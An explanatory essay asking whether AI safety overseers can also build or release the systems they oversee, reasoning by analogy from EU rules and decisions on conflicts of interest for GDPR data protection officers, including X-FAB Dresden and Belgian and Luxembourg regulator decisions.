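# Can an AI safety overseer also run the systems they oversee? What the rules for EU data protection officers suggest

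## The data protection officer and the AI safety overseer

Companies that develop advanced AI models, and government agencies that use or test them, assign some staff to check that the systems are safe, and those staff may also have other jobs in the same organisation. Suppose that before a company releases a new model, one person must say whether the tests for dangerous abilities are good enough and whether the safeguards work. The same person leads the team that built the model, has agreed the release date with the product managers, and will have to explain any delay to the chief executive. Can one person do both jobs properly? If not, which part of the second job has to go?

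The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises on the handling of personal data and monitors it from inside. The DPO is a useful comparison for the AI safety overseer because regulators and courts have already examined the other jobs that DPOs hold. The main judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), from the regulators' joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), reports on an EU-wide investigation into how organisations appoint and treat their DPOs.

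These rules do not govern AI safety roles as such. An AI company may well have a DPO, but that DPO's role concerns personal data and includes no mandate over whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Any lesson for AI safety is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how alike the two jobs are.

### What a data protection officer does

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed (the "purposes and means" of processing). A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller. A firm that handles data on another organisation's behalf is a "processor", and the rules on DPOs apply to it too.

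Article 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) obliges controllers and processors to appoint a DPO in three situations:

- A public authority or body processes the data, unless it is a court acting in its judicial capacity.
- The organisation's core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale.
- Its core activities consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions.

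The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016) use examples to explain "core activities" and "large scale". The Working Party was the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board, which has since endorsed the guidelines, as Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, notes. A private security firm that watches shopping centres must appoint a DPO, because surveillance is its core activity and requires personal data. Paying staff and running office IT are not core activities, since they only support an organisation's main work. The guidelines set no numerical threshold for "large scale", but consider how many people the data concern, how much data there is, how long the processing lasts and how wide an area it covers. Processing patient files counts as large scale for a hospital but not for a single doctor.

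An organisation outside these situations can still appoint a DPO voluntarily, and all the rules then apply. It can also hire a privacy adviser who isn't subject to those rules, but it should make clear to staff, regulators and the public that the adviser is not a DPO. The Working Party applied this advice even to chief privacy officers, some of whom lack the resources or guarantees of independence that the law requires for a DPO. Anyone who holds the title of DPO therefore has a defined set of tasks and protections.

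Article 39 of the GDPR lists the DPO's tasks. The DPO informs and advises the organisation, and the employees who process data, about their legal obligations. The DPO also monitors whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, other data protection law and its own policies, including the assignment of responsibilities, staff training and audits. When asked, the DPO advises on data protection impact assessments, which are risk analyses that a controller must carry out before certain kinds of high-risk processing. The DPO also cooperates with the data protection authority and acts as its contact point. The DPO must take account of risk in all these tasks, which the Article 29 Working Party took to mean putting the most effort where the danger to people is greatest.

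Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Its managers decide whether to buy the software and what data to feed it. The DPO can advise them on whether they need an impact assessment, what method to follow and which safeguards to add. After the assessment, the DPO can also advise on whether they did it correctly and whether its conclusion, including any decision to go ahead, complies with the law. The managers don't need the DPO's approval at any stage and may reject the advice, though they should then record their reasons in writing. After the launch, the DPO checks what the hospital does with the data and recommends changes.

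The DPO does not approve processing. The Working Party stated that a DPO's autonomy brings no decision-making powers beyond the Article 39 tasks. The organisation also remains responsible for compliance. Article 24 requires the controller to put suitable measures in place and to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a DPO is not personally responsible when the organisation falls short.

Article 39 sets the DPO's minimum tasks, so an organisation may add others. For example, many DPOs keep the register of processing operations, although the law puts that duty on the controller. The Working Party had no objection, because a register is a tool for monitoring. But the core of the conflict-of-interests rule in Article 38(6) is that a DPO cannot hold a second job that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes data. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the DPO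 cannot do both because the DPO must review those decisions independently.

### Advising, monitoring and approving

An AI safety overseer is a person whose job is to check, advise on or approve an organisation's AI systems on safety grounds. Examples include the head of a safety team, a chief risk officer, a member of a release committee, and an official who reviews AI systems before a government agency uses them. Their powers can differ widely.

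*Advising* means giving a view before someone else decides. The overseer might tell the chief executive that a test for dangerous abilities was too easy, and the chief executive might release the model anyway.

*Monitoring* means checking what the organisation does against a standard. For an AI developer, the standard is often its safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The overseer checks whether staff ran the tests the framework calls for and whether the safeguards the company announced are switched on.

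*Approving* means holding part of the decision. The model does not go out until the overseer agrees.

A DPO advises and monitors. An AI safety overseer may do either or both, or may approve as well, and an outsider can't tell which from the job title. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in the first version of its safety framework to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, but that title doesn't show what the officer can stop.

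Which powers an overseer has matters because a second job building the system damages each power differently. If the adviser also built the model, the chief executive loses a second opinion. If the monitor built it, they are reviewing their own work. People tend to miss the same problems when inspecting a system as they did when building it, and they have reasons not to look too hard. The damage is greatest with an approver, since a builder who can approve the release may face no further check.

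Approval also creates a problem that the DPO never faces. An approver who agrees to a release on condition that the company adds a certain filter has helped to decide how the system works. If the same person later monitors whether that filter was enough, they are reviewing their own decision, even if they hold no other post. The comparison with the DPO therefore fits best for overseers who advise and monitor. An approver's wrong judgment does more harm than an adviser's, which is a reason to separate approvers further from the builders, but the DPO rules offer no model of an independent approver.

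### Operating duties

The overseer's second job involves operating duties, which are responsibilities for building, releasing, selling or running AI systems, or the infrastructure they run on. Researchers with these duties decide what data to train a model on and when a training run is finished. Product managers decide which customers get which features, and when. Infrastructure staff run the computing clusters and control who can access an unreleased model.

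*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who holds such duties at each level of an AI company. The lowest level consists of research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects, at a medium-sized laboratory, and managers of individual AI products at a large technology company. Managers of whole areas, such as reinforcement learning or gaming, are above them. The top level consists of the executives responsible for research or products, such as a chief scientific officer or chief technology officer.

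Operating duties include safety work. On Schuett's account, the people who build AI systems also manage the risks. They may train a model further on carefully chosen examples to make it behave better, or let customers use it only through a controlled interface. A researcher who teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is doing safety work and also building the model. Someone who tests whether the model still refuses under pressure is overseeing it, though both might have "safety" in their job title.

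Operating and overseeing can be hard to separate in security roles. The governance writer Norman Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that information security staff design and operate controls while also advising and challenging other departments. At an AI company, the person who sets access rules for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is running infrastructure. If that person also certifies that the rules would stop a thief, they are assessing their own work.

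### The three lines model

Companies in other industries sort these roles with a standard scheme called the three lines model. It probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line delivers the organisation's products and manages the risks that come with them. The second line supports the first with expertise, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board.

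In an AI company, the research lead who trains a model is in the first line. A chief risk officer who questions the lead's risk assessment is in the second, and the chief audit executive, who examines whether that questioning works, is in the third. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) has a similar structure, in which the head of research reports to the chief executive and the risk team reports to the board or its risk committee.

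AI safety teams are harder to place. The 2025 profile lists the technical safety team as a possible part of the second line, but Schuett concluded that companies should arguably avoid giving safety teams that role. Such teams could do second-line work, though in practice they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett also offered a test for lawyers and compliance staff. They belong to the second line if they only support others and have no power to decide, and they can belong to the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same test, an AI safety overseer who approves releases belongs at least partly to the first line.

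In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, three-quarters of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own, including a small survey at German multinationals in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Schuett also reviewed critics of the model, who say that second-line staff are often too close to the people who chase profit and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Putting one person in both lines would solve the information problem but make the lack of independence much worse.

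AI developers have also been slow to build the third line, internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers buy outside tests of particular models and safeguards, but it found little evidence that anyone checks company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. It proposes that internal auditors examine, among other things, the release gates and the powers to override them. Such an auditor would be well placed to notice when the same person both seeks and approves a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored at least one developer's framework zero on audit, finding no mention of internal or external audit in it.

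The Three Lines Model requires strict separation only for the third line, internal audit. In the model's standard text until July 2026, the IIA allowed organisations to combine first- and second-line roles, even in one person, and accepted that the second line is never fully independent of management. Internal auditors, by contrast, must not take management decisions, and must decline to give assurance on activities for which they are or recently were responsible. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the July 2026 revision keeps this core structure but expects the second line to stay separate enough from the first to spot emerging risks. The IIA's *Statements of Position* also call for safeguards when a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties.

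Under Article 39, a DPO advises the people who process data and monitors what they do, which is second-line work. But EU law gives DPOs less freedom to mix roles than the IIA's 2020 model gives the second line. Under that model, one manager can both run a system and monitor its risks. A company that allowed this would still break the GDPR if the manager were its DPO and running the system meant deciding why and how to process personal data.

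## When a second job becomes a conflict of interests

Article 38(6) of the GDPR allows a DPO to take on other tasks and duties, but requires the organisation to ensure that these "do not result in a conflict of interests". The regulation doesn't define a conflict or list any forbidden jobs, so regulators and courts have had to work out where the limit lies. The duty falls on the controller or processor, not the DPO, and a breach risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of the organisation's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *In-house DPOs*, by the lawyers Van Asbroeck, Boardman and Rezzouk-Hammachi.

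### The Working Party's list of conflicting posts

The Article 29 Working Party addressed this question in section 3.5 of its guidelines, revised in April 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect. Its main rule is that a DPO cannot hold a position that leads them to determine the purposes and means of processing personal data. As a rule of thumb, the Working Party listed posts that may conflict with the DPO's role: chief executive, chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief medical officer, and head of marketing, human resources or IT.

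A head of marketing decides which customers to profile and what to offer them. A head of human resources decides what the company records about its staff, and a head of IT chooses the systems that store it. A DPO who also held one of these posts would have to scrutinise processing on which they had taken the key decisions, as Van Asbroeck and colleagues put it.

The list is only a guide, because job titles mean different things in different organisations. The Working Party wanted each case judged on the organisation's own structure. It also warned that junior roles can create a conflict if they involve the same decisions. An analyst who chooses which customer records to feed into a credit-scoring tool could have a conflict, even if nobody reports to them.

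The Working Party said that a conflict may also arise when an organisation asks an external DPO to represent it in court in a data protection case. This example doesn't fit its main rule, because a courtroom lawyer doesn't decide why or how the client uses data. But the lawyer has to argue the client's side, and may have told the client earlier, as DPO, that the processing was unlawful. The Working Party evidently thought that a DPO could have a conflict without making decisions about data.

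The guidelines treat lack of time as a separate problem. A part-time DPO may neglect the role because other work is more pressing, even if that work has nothing to do with personal data. The Working Party recommended setting a percentage of working time for the DPO role and drawing up a work plan. More hours would help an overworked DPO, but they would not remove the conflict of interests when a head of marketing serves as DPO and has to review their own campaigns.

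To prevent conflicts, the Working Party suggested that organisations identify incompatible posts in advance, write internal rules about them and word vacancy notices precisely. An organisation can also declare that its DPO has no conflict, to make staff aware of the rule. If an outside firm supplies a team to do the DPO's work, every member must be free of conflicts.

### The works council chair at X-FAB Dresden

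The guidelines do not bind courts. The Court of Justice gave its own reading of Article 38(6) in 2023, in a case about a job that isn't on the Working Party's list.

A German works council is a body that employees elect to represent them to their employer. The employer only has to inform or consult the council on some matters, but needs its consent on others, such as equipment that monitors staff. FC, as the Court called him, had worked at X-FAB Dresden since 1993 and chaired its works council. He was also vice-chair of a central works council for three companies in the group. In June 2015, X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him as their DPO, because they wanted the same standard of data protection throughout the group.

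In September 2017, the data protection commissioner for the state of Thuringia raised doubts about FC holding both posts. *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), the final judgment in the case by Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), records that the parent company first replied that the posts were compatible, citing a 2011 ruling by the same court. In November the commissioner concluded that FC had never validly become DPO, so the company had been without one since 2015. The commissioner threatened to install a DPO officially and warned of a possible fine of up to €50,000. The companies removed FC on 1 December 2017.

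FC sued to keep the post, and two lower courts agreed with him. The Bundesarbeitsgericht then referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Most concerned dismissal, but one was whether a DPO who also chairs the works council has a conflict of interests. The Court broadened this last question to when a conflict exists, and answered it in stages.

Article 38(6) expressly lets a DPO perform other tasks, so the Court found no "fundamental incompatibility" between being a DPO and doing other work for the same organisation (paragraph 40).

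The Court then gave "conflict of interests" its everyday meaning, read in light of the rule's purpose. An organisation must not give its DPO tasks or duties that "could impair" their work as DPO (paragraph 41). The rule is meant to preserve the DPO's functional independence, so that even if they are an employee, they can carry out their DPO tasks without instruction, penalty or a competing duty (paragraph 42).

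The Court then said that a DPO's task of monitoring compliance includes independently reviewing the objectives and methods of processing (the English judgment's phrase for "purposes and means"). A DPO therefore cannot have tasks that would result in the DPO determining those objectives and methods (paragraph 44).

National courts must decide case by case whether a conflict exists, considering all the relevant circumstances, in particular the organisation's structure, the applicable rules and any internal policies (paragraph 45). The Court did not decide whether FC himself had a conflict.

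The judgment doesn't settle whether a DPO who makes decisions about the objectives and methods of processing always has a conflict of interests. In paragraph 44 the Court wrote that a DPO "cannot" have tasks that involve determining objectives and methods, but its formal answer says only that a conflict "may exist" in that situation. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the case-by-case assessment as a question of fact. The national court finds out whether the second job involves such decisions, and if it does, there is a conflict. On a looser reading, a court could find that a DPO makes some of these decisions and still has no conflict, perhaps because the decisions are trivial. The formal answer allows this looser reading, but the Court's reasoning favours the stricter one, since a person can't independently review their own choice, however good the company's policies are.

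The Court also wrote that the ban on determining objectives and methods follows "in particular" from what it had said before. That suggests the ban is one application of the wider test in paragraph 41, and that other tasks, such as the courtroom role in the Working Party's example, could also impair a DPO's work.

### How the German court applied the test

The case went back to the Bundesarbeitsgericht, which ruled against FC on 6 June 2023. It applied an older German statute because the companies had removed him almost six months before the GDPR took effect. Under that statute, an employer needed an important reason to remove a DPO. A DPO's lack of the "reliability" that the role required was such a reason, and a conflict of interests could undermine reliability.

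The judges held that the standard for a conflict was the same under the old and new laws, because German legislators had stated that the new provision on removal corresponded to the old one. This allowed the judges to use the Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR. The judgment is not itself a ruling under Article 38(6), but German courts would probably treat a works council chair the same way under the GDPR.

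The Bundesarbeitsgericht disagreed with the Thuringian commissioner on one point, holding that FC's appointment had been valid because the old statute did not void the appointment of an unreliable DPO. If it had, the statutory powers to remove an unreliable DPO would have had little use. FC had therefore been the DPO for two and a half years despite the conflict.

The judges then considered how serious a conflict must be. It justifies removing a DPO only if it calls the DPO's independence into question, and not every overlap between two jobs does that. The law allows an organisation to appoint one of its own employees as DPO, even though an employee who monitors how the organisation handles data, including staff data, must also monitor themselves. The law also accepts that DPOs will sometimes have to examine the results of their own advice.

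The judges held that a conflict generally reaches that level when the second job gives the DPO a shaping influence (*gestaltender Einfluss*) on the organisation's data processing. They presented this as an application of the Court of Justice's test, although the phrase sounds broader than "determining" purposes and means, because people can shape a decision without having the final say. They then showed that a works council does determine purposes and means.

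A works council can use personal data only for the tasks that German law gives it, so the law limits its purposes. Within those limits, the council decides by resolution which information about employees it needs from the employer for a particular task, and how to use it. It also chooses the means: whether to keep the data on paper or electronically, which software to use, who has access and how long to store the data. The judges did not think it mattered that the employer supplies the computers.

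This would be a problem only if the DPO had something to do with the council's data. It was disputed whether a DPO could inspect a works council under the old statute, and the judges left that question open. For them, it was enough that the DPO had to check whether the employer could lawfully give the council the data it asked for. Suppose a council wants health information about some employees and has decided how to protect it. The chair presents the request to the employer and explains the safeguards. The employer then asks its DPO, who at X-FAB was also the council's chair, whether the safeguards are good enough for it to hand over the information.

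FC could also have had to check agreements that he had helped to reach. Works councils and employers make binding agreements on matters such as monitoring equipment, and a DPO has to check whether the employer follows data protection law when carrying them out.

The judges put most weight on the chair's role as the council's representative. They thought the conflict was stronger because the chair has no special power to decide for the council. The members decide on a request together, and the chair must present it to the employer even after voting against it, but a DPO must judge the same request neutrally and with only data protection in mind. A person with both duties lacks the necessary neutrality and distance because of how the two offices work, whatever that person's character.

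The judges did not decide whether an ordinary member of a works council can be a DPO. Ordinary members also vote on how the council uses data, so the judges could easily have answered the question if voting were clearly enough to create a conflict. By leaving it open, they suggested that the chair's duty to represent the council made a difference.

It is also unclear whether any chairs are exempt. The headnote to the judgment states flatly that the two sets of duties are incompatible. The court's press release, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023), is more cautious, saying that the chair's position "typically" stands in the way. In practice the room for exceptions looks small, because the judges reasoned almost entirely from the duties that German law gives every works council chair, rather than from how X-FAB organised its business. A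 case-by-case test can therefore still lead to the same result for nearly everyone in the same position.

### A risk of impairment is enough

FC lost his post as DPO because the companies considered it incompatible with his works council office, not because he had done it badly. Neither court pointed to any occasion on which he had favoured the works council as DPO. The Court of Justice's test is whether a second job "could impair" the DPO's work, so nobody has to prove that it has.

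A regulator that had to prove harm would catch only the most careless offenders. If a DPO overlooks a problem because they helped to cause it, the only evidence may be a report that mentions no problem, and an honest DPO who had looked properly and found nothing would have written the same report.

The disadvantage of this test is that a company may have to remove a DPO who is honest and does the job well. The test would also go too far if any imaginable impairment counted, because almost any second job could affect a DPO's judgment in some way. The German judges prevent this by requiring that the conflict be serious enough to call the DPO's independence into question. They still decide this by looking at what the two jobs involve, and don't need evidence of misconduct.

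### Self-review, money and loyalty

People use "conflict of interests" for several different problems. The ban on determining purposes and means is meant to prevent self-review, which is judging decisions that one made or helped to make. For example, a head of marketing who is also the DPO might design a customer database and then have to assess whether it is lawful. They may gain nothing by approving it, but finding fault with it would mean admitting a mistake.

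Someone whose bonus depends on a product's sales has a reason to approve it even if they had no part in designing it. Article 38(6) deals with such financial interests only indirectly. It covers conflicts that result from a DPO's other "tasks and duties", and owning shares is neither. A sales target that comes with a second job fits the wording more easily. The GDPR also accepts some financial interest, since it allows a DPO to be an employee who depends on the organisation for a salary. A rule modelled on Article 38(6) might not cover an AI safety overseer who has no operating duties but owns a large holding of the developer's shares, even though that holding would give them a strong reason to favour a release.

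Loyalty to another group is a third problem. The Working Party's courtroom lawyer has to defend the organisation, and a works council chair has to present the council's position. This duty to take one side creates a conflict even if they did not make the decision in question and do not gain money from it. FC's case also involved self-review, because he took part in the council's decisions and then represented them. A rule that protected DPOs only from pressure by their employers would not have covered his conflict, because his loyalty was to the employees' representatives.

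Before the X-FAB judgment, inspectors at the Belgian Data Protection Authority had argued that conflicts are not limited to people who determine purposes and means. In the case that led to the authority's *Décision quant au fond n° 18/2020* (2020), they cited German practice and legal writing, which also considered whether a person with authority in the company was monitoring themselves, whether the company had internal rules on conflicts, and whether the person had major operational responsibility affecting personal data. The chamber that decided the case did not need to adopt this broader view, because it found that the DPO did determine purposes and means.

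### The Belgian erasure case

A smaller case, which the Belgian authority decided on 28 May 2019, is a useful test of these distinctions because the problem arose without a second post. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can in certain circumstances require an organisation to erase their data. Article 38(4) allows them to contact the DPO about this and their other rights, but the DPO in this case stated that he had decided to delete a person's data.

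The authority held that the controller must take such decisions itself under Articles 12 and 17, even though people may send their requests to the DPO (Global Compliance News, 2020). It issued a warning for an infringement of Article 38(6) and published its decision, but imposed no fine. Van Asbroeck and colleagues also report the authority's view that a DPO should advise the controller on whether to delete the data, but should not decide.

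At first sight, this seems a strange use of a rule about conflicts. The authority did not object that the DPO ran a department or sold a product. He was handling a request that the GDPR allowed the person to send him, and his decision to delete the data may have been what the person wanted.

The objection is that the DPO would be reviewing their own decisions. An organisation can't always delete data on request, for example when another law obliges it to keep the records. Someone has to decide whether an exception applies, and the DPO has to monitor whether the organisation gets such decisions right. If the DPO also makes these decisions, that check is no longer independent. The same problem arises if the DPO refuses a request and the person complains, since the complaint may well go to the DPO. This conflict can exist even if the DPO has no financial interest or outside loyalty and decides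 every request correctly.

It is harder to say whether the case fits the ban on determining purposes and means. Deleting one person's file doesn't settle why an organisation collects data or which systems it uses. But a DPO who answers every erasure request will in effect decide how long the organisation keeps some of its data, and the German judges counted storage periods among the means of processing. The Court of Justice's wider test fits better, because taking decisions that one must later monitor "could impair" the monitoring. But the Belgian warning is weaker evidence of what EU law requires than the X-FAB judgment, because it came from a single national authority almost four years earlier.

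There is also the practical objection that a manager's sign-off can delay a decision without changing it. The DPO often knows more about erasure than anyone else in the organisation, and many requests have an obvious answer, so the manager may simply sign whatever the DPO recommends. The Belgian view depends on the manager being free to disagree and taking responsibility for the result. Where managers never read the advice before signing, the DPO is really making the decisions.

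The DPO can still receive the request, check whether an exception applies and recommend an answer, leaving the decision to the controller. The DPO may later have to review advice that turned out to be wrong, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht accepted that kind of self-review as part of the job. It differs from reviewing one's own decision because someone else has considered the advice and could have rejected it.

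The Belgian Data Protection Authority applied the same division of work to data breaches in its 2020 decision on a large telecoms company. The company's DPO independently analysed the privacy risks and advised managers before they reached their conclusion. The managers then told the DPO what they had decided. The authority approved of this procedure but still fined the company €50,000, because the DPO was also in charge of compliance, risk management and internal audit.

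## DPOs who also headed compliance, risk or audit

In 2020 and 2021 the Belgian and Luxembourg regulators found a conflict of interests in three appointments of a DPO who also headed compliance, risk or audit. These are harder cases than a head of marketing, because people in these roles launch no products and their job is to find fault with other departments' work. A company looking for a DPO may think of them first, since they know the rules, have access to every department and are used to giving unwelcome advice. An AI safety overseer could be in a similar position, for instance by running a risk department that builds no models.

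### The Proximus decision

Proximus, Belgium's largest telecoms operator, invited some of its self-employed and professional customers to switch from paper bills to electronic ones. It made a mistake in selecting email addresses, so some invitations, and later some bills, went to secondary contacts in the customer database who might have no direct link with the customer. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020) does not name the company, but Proximus confirmed to Computable, an IT news site, that it was the company fined.

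The authority's front-line staff, who handled the breach, began to ask how the company dealt with data breaches in general. In July 2019 the authority's management committee sent the case to its inspectors with concerns about whether the company was cooperating, how it rated the risk of a breach, and whether its DPO was independent and properly involved. By the time the case reached the Litigation Chamber, which decides such matters, it was no longer about the misdirected bills. Proximus called this a "fishing expedition". The chamber replied that the company had been free to answer every finding, in writing and at a hearing.

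The chamber rejected most of the inspectors' complaints. The inspectors had accused Proximus of obstruction, citing web pages that describe ten common tactics for resisting criticism and claiming that the company had used five of them. The chamber found that Proximus had sent detailed replies and repeatedly offered to talk. The inspectors also objected that the company had rated every breach in the past year as low or negligible risk without explaining why. The chamber held that Proximus was wrong to think it owed the authority no detailed account, but that it had eventually explained its method.

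The remaining complaint that failed was about the DPO's role in assessing data breaches. An internal table of responsibilities listed the DPO as someone to "inform" of the result rather than "consult", and Proximus argued that the GDPR required no more. The chamber disagreed, saying that a DPO who only hears of decisions afterwards has no real role. But it found no infringement, because in practice the DPO gave advice before managers decided.

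The remaining issue was whether the DPO had a conflict of interests. As director of audit, risk and compliance, the DPO also headed those three departments. Proximus argued that all three only advised the rest of the company, and that their head therefore never decided why or how Proximus processed personal data. It also cited a charter on the DPO's position, which its audit committee had approved on 29 July 2019, after the authority had twice written to question that position. The inspectors did not accept that a document proved independence.

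The chamber replied that a department's advisory role doesn't carry over to the person who runs it. An audit department may be independent of the marketing department without being independent of its own head. The chamber reasoned that someone responsible for a department determines the purposes and means of the processing inside it. Suppose the head of a compliance department decides what goes into its files on employees suspected of taking bribes, who may read them and when to destroy them. If the head is also the DPO, there is no independent DPO to check those decisions. The chamber concluded that combining the roles deprived each of the three departments of any independent supervision by the DPO.

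The chamber was also concerned about confidentiality. Article 38(5) of the GDPR binds DPOs to confidentiality, and employees may need to speak to them in confidence. At the hearing, the chamber asked how a DPO could also run internal audits that might lead to someone's dismissal. It distinguished between analysing a process and assessing how employees do their jobs, and thought the latter contradicted the DPO's position of trust. Proximus answered that its head of audit neither assessed individual employees nor took decisions about them. The chamber wrote only that combining the roles might not protect staff confidentiality enough. As A&L Goodbody's *Belgian DPA issues €50,000 fine for DPO’s conflicting company roles* points out, it did not find a breach of Article 38(5).

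The chamber saw no sign that Proximus had broken the rule on purpose, but called the breach a serious failing (*manquement grave*), which the law firm A&L Goodbody translates as "significant negligence". The Working Party's guidelines had been available since December 2016, and a company that handles the data of millions of people should have prepared for the GDPR. The conflict lasted from 25 May 2018, when the regulation began to apply, until at least the hearing in February 2020.

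The chamber fined Proximus €50,000 and gave it three months to remove the conflict. This was the authority's highest fine up to then, according to Global Compliance News, but it was tiny for a company with a turnover of almost €3.9 billion in 2019. Proximus told Computable that it still believed its arrangement complied with the GDPR but would change the DPO's position as ordered.

### A bank's "second line" defence

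The next Belgian case began with a customer who wanted a bank to spell their name correctly. The bank's central computer system dated from 1995 and could not handle accented letters. After a first decision in 2019 and a court judgment, the authority's inspectors examined the bank's systems more widely. They also objected that its DPO headed three services: operational risk management, information risk management and a special investigation unit.

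The bank's defence, set out in the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 141/2021 du 16 décembre 2021* (2021), was more developed than Proximus's. The bank placed all three services in the second line of the three lines model, arguing that they set frameworks, supervised and carried out checks, while the first line decided how to use customers' data. In support, it cited an April 2021 decision by the same authority. The Litigation Chamber didn't discuss that decision, but replied that it had to judge each organisation on its own structure.

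This time the chamber looked for evidence of what the departments did. At the hearing, it asked how the second line obtained its information and established that the second line needed data from the first line to check the first line's work. The bank's register of processing activities listed many categories of personal data that the second line handled, and the entry for the investigation unit included data on criminal matters. The chamber concluded that the second line processed personal data and itself determined the purposes and means.

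The bank objected that its second-line staff only read the data. It argued that looking up a customer's file does not make an employee a controller, or else every employee would be one. It said it had listed the data categories in the register only as a precaution, because staff might come across such data during a check.

The chamber accepted that reading a file doesn't make an employee a separate controller. But the GDPR counts consulting data as processing, and someone in the bank had to decide what data the second line would consult and why. The chamber held that the head of the three services made those decisions. This is a good answer to the bank's defence, because a unit that investigates suspected offences has to choose whom to look into, which records to collect and how long to keep them, even if it never sells an account or approves a loan.

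The chamber also argued, less convincingly, that the second line helped determine the purposes and means of the first line's processing by deciding what information the first line had to hand over. But every DPO needs information from other departments, and the GDPR requires organisations to provide it. A DPO who asks the marketing department for a sample of customer records is also deciding what marketing must supply. If that counted as determining the purposes and means of marketing's processing, DPOs would create a conflict of interest simply by doing their job.

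The authority reduced its planned fine from €100,000 to €75,000 because the bank had no earlier infringements and nobody had established any harm to customers, though the bank hadn't shown there was none. The bank complained that it would pay more than Proximus for the same breach despite its lower turnover. In response, the chamber pointed to how long the conflict had lasted. The bank had adopted a policy on conflicts in January 2020 and rules for its DPO that October, after the Proximus decision, but it did not have a full-time DPO until 1 July 2021, more than three years after the GDPR began to apply.

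The chamber fined the bank only for the DPO's conflict of interest, which put independent supervision at risk. It also found that the bank had infringed customers' right to have their names corrected, but it imposed no penalty for this because the bank had since worked to adapt its systems.

No court appears to have overturned either Belgian decision, although the evidence is indirect. Each company had thirty days to appeal to the Market Court in Brussels. When that court annulled part of the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 199/2025 van 27 november 2025* (2025), the authority added a notice of the annulment at the top of the published decision. The published texts of the Proximus and bank decisions have no such notice.

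### Luxembourg's head of compliance

Luxembourg's CNPD was more lenient with a life insurer. In 2018 the CNPD had opened 25 audits of how public and private organisations used their DPOs. The insurer's DPO was also its head of compliance and its money laundering reporting officer, the person responsible for reporting suspicious dealings. Anti-money-laundering checks require insurers to collect personal data about their clients, and this insurer's compliance department was involved in that work.

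The insurer planned to have the DPO's superior countersign the processing concerned if a conflict arose over the compliance department's anti-money-laundering work. The CNPD's investigator found this inadequate because the DPO, as head of compliance, would still help to set up that processing. Even with a countersignature, the DPO would be reviewing their own work. The investigator suggested that a deputy from outside the anti-money-laundering team could review the processing instead.

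In November 2019 the insurer told the CNPD that it had appointed two deputies. The chief risk officer would cover the compliance department's processing, and a senior compliance specialist would cover all other processing. The specialist became the DPO on 1 April 2021.

The CNPD still found a breach in its *Décision de la Commission nationale siégeant en formation restreinte* (number 37FR/2021, 13 October 2021), because the insurer had made these changes only after the investigation began. It reprimanded the insurer for the breach and for a four-month delay in sending the CNPD its DPO's contact details. It did not fine the insurer, and it saw no need to order further changes because the new DPO did not head compliance. The insurer could have challenged the decision in the administrative tribunal within three months, but it had little to gain.

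The investigator looked at one kind of processing, the checks against money laundering, and asked whether the DPO had helped to set it up. The Belgian authority's reasoning was broader because it was based on the position of department head.

### Testing the Belgian argument

The Belgian argument has four premises:

1. A DPO must independently check how every department processes personal data.
2. Compliance, risk and audit departments process personal data themselves.
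3. The head of a department determines why and how it does so.
4. Nobody can independently check their own decisions.

It follows that the head of one of these departments cannot be a fully independent DPO.

The GDPR supports the DPO's duty to check every department, since Article 39 makes no exception for departments that check others. These departments nearly always process personal data. For example, auditors read employees' expense claims, and risk analysts study records of fraud.

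The claim about department heads is more doubtful. In the Proximus case, the chamber said that responsibility for a department "incontestably" involves determining purposes and means, but it identified no such decision by the DPO. A department head might decide very little. The law may determine which clients the department must identify, the board may approve the audit plan, and the IT department may choose the software.

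Still, a head of compliance usually has some choice within those limits, probably at least as much as a works council has. In the X-FAB case, the German judges held that a works council determines purposes and means. It is therefore reasonable to presume that department heads do too, provided that a company can rebut the presumption.

Proximus had little chance of showing that its DPO had no incompatible tasks. The chamber wrote that the company had not shown this, which in effect put the burden of proof on Proximus. It then inferred an incompatible task from the fact that the DPO was responsible for the departments. A company in this position would need to show that somebody else decided how the departments handled data, and the chamber might well have then asked in what sense the DPO still headed them. In the bank's case, there was at least evidence from the bank's own register.

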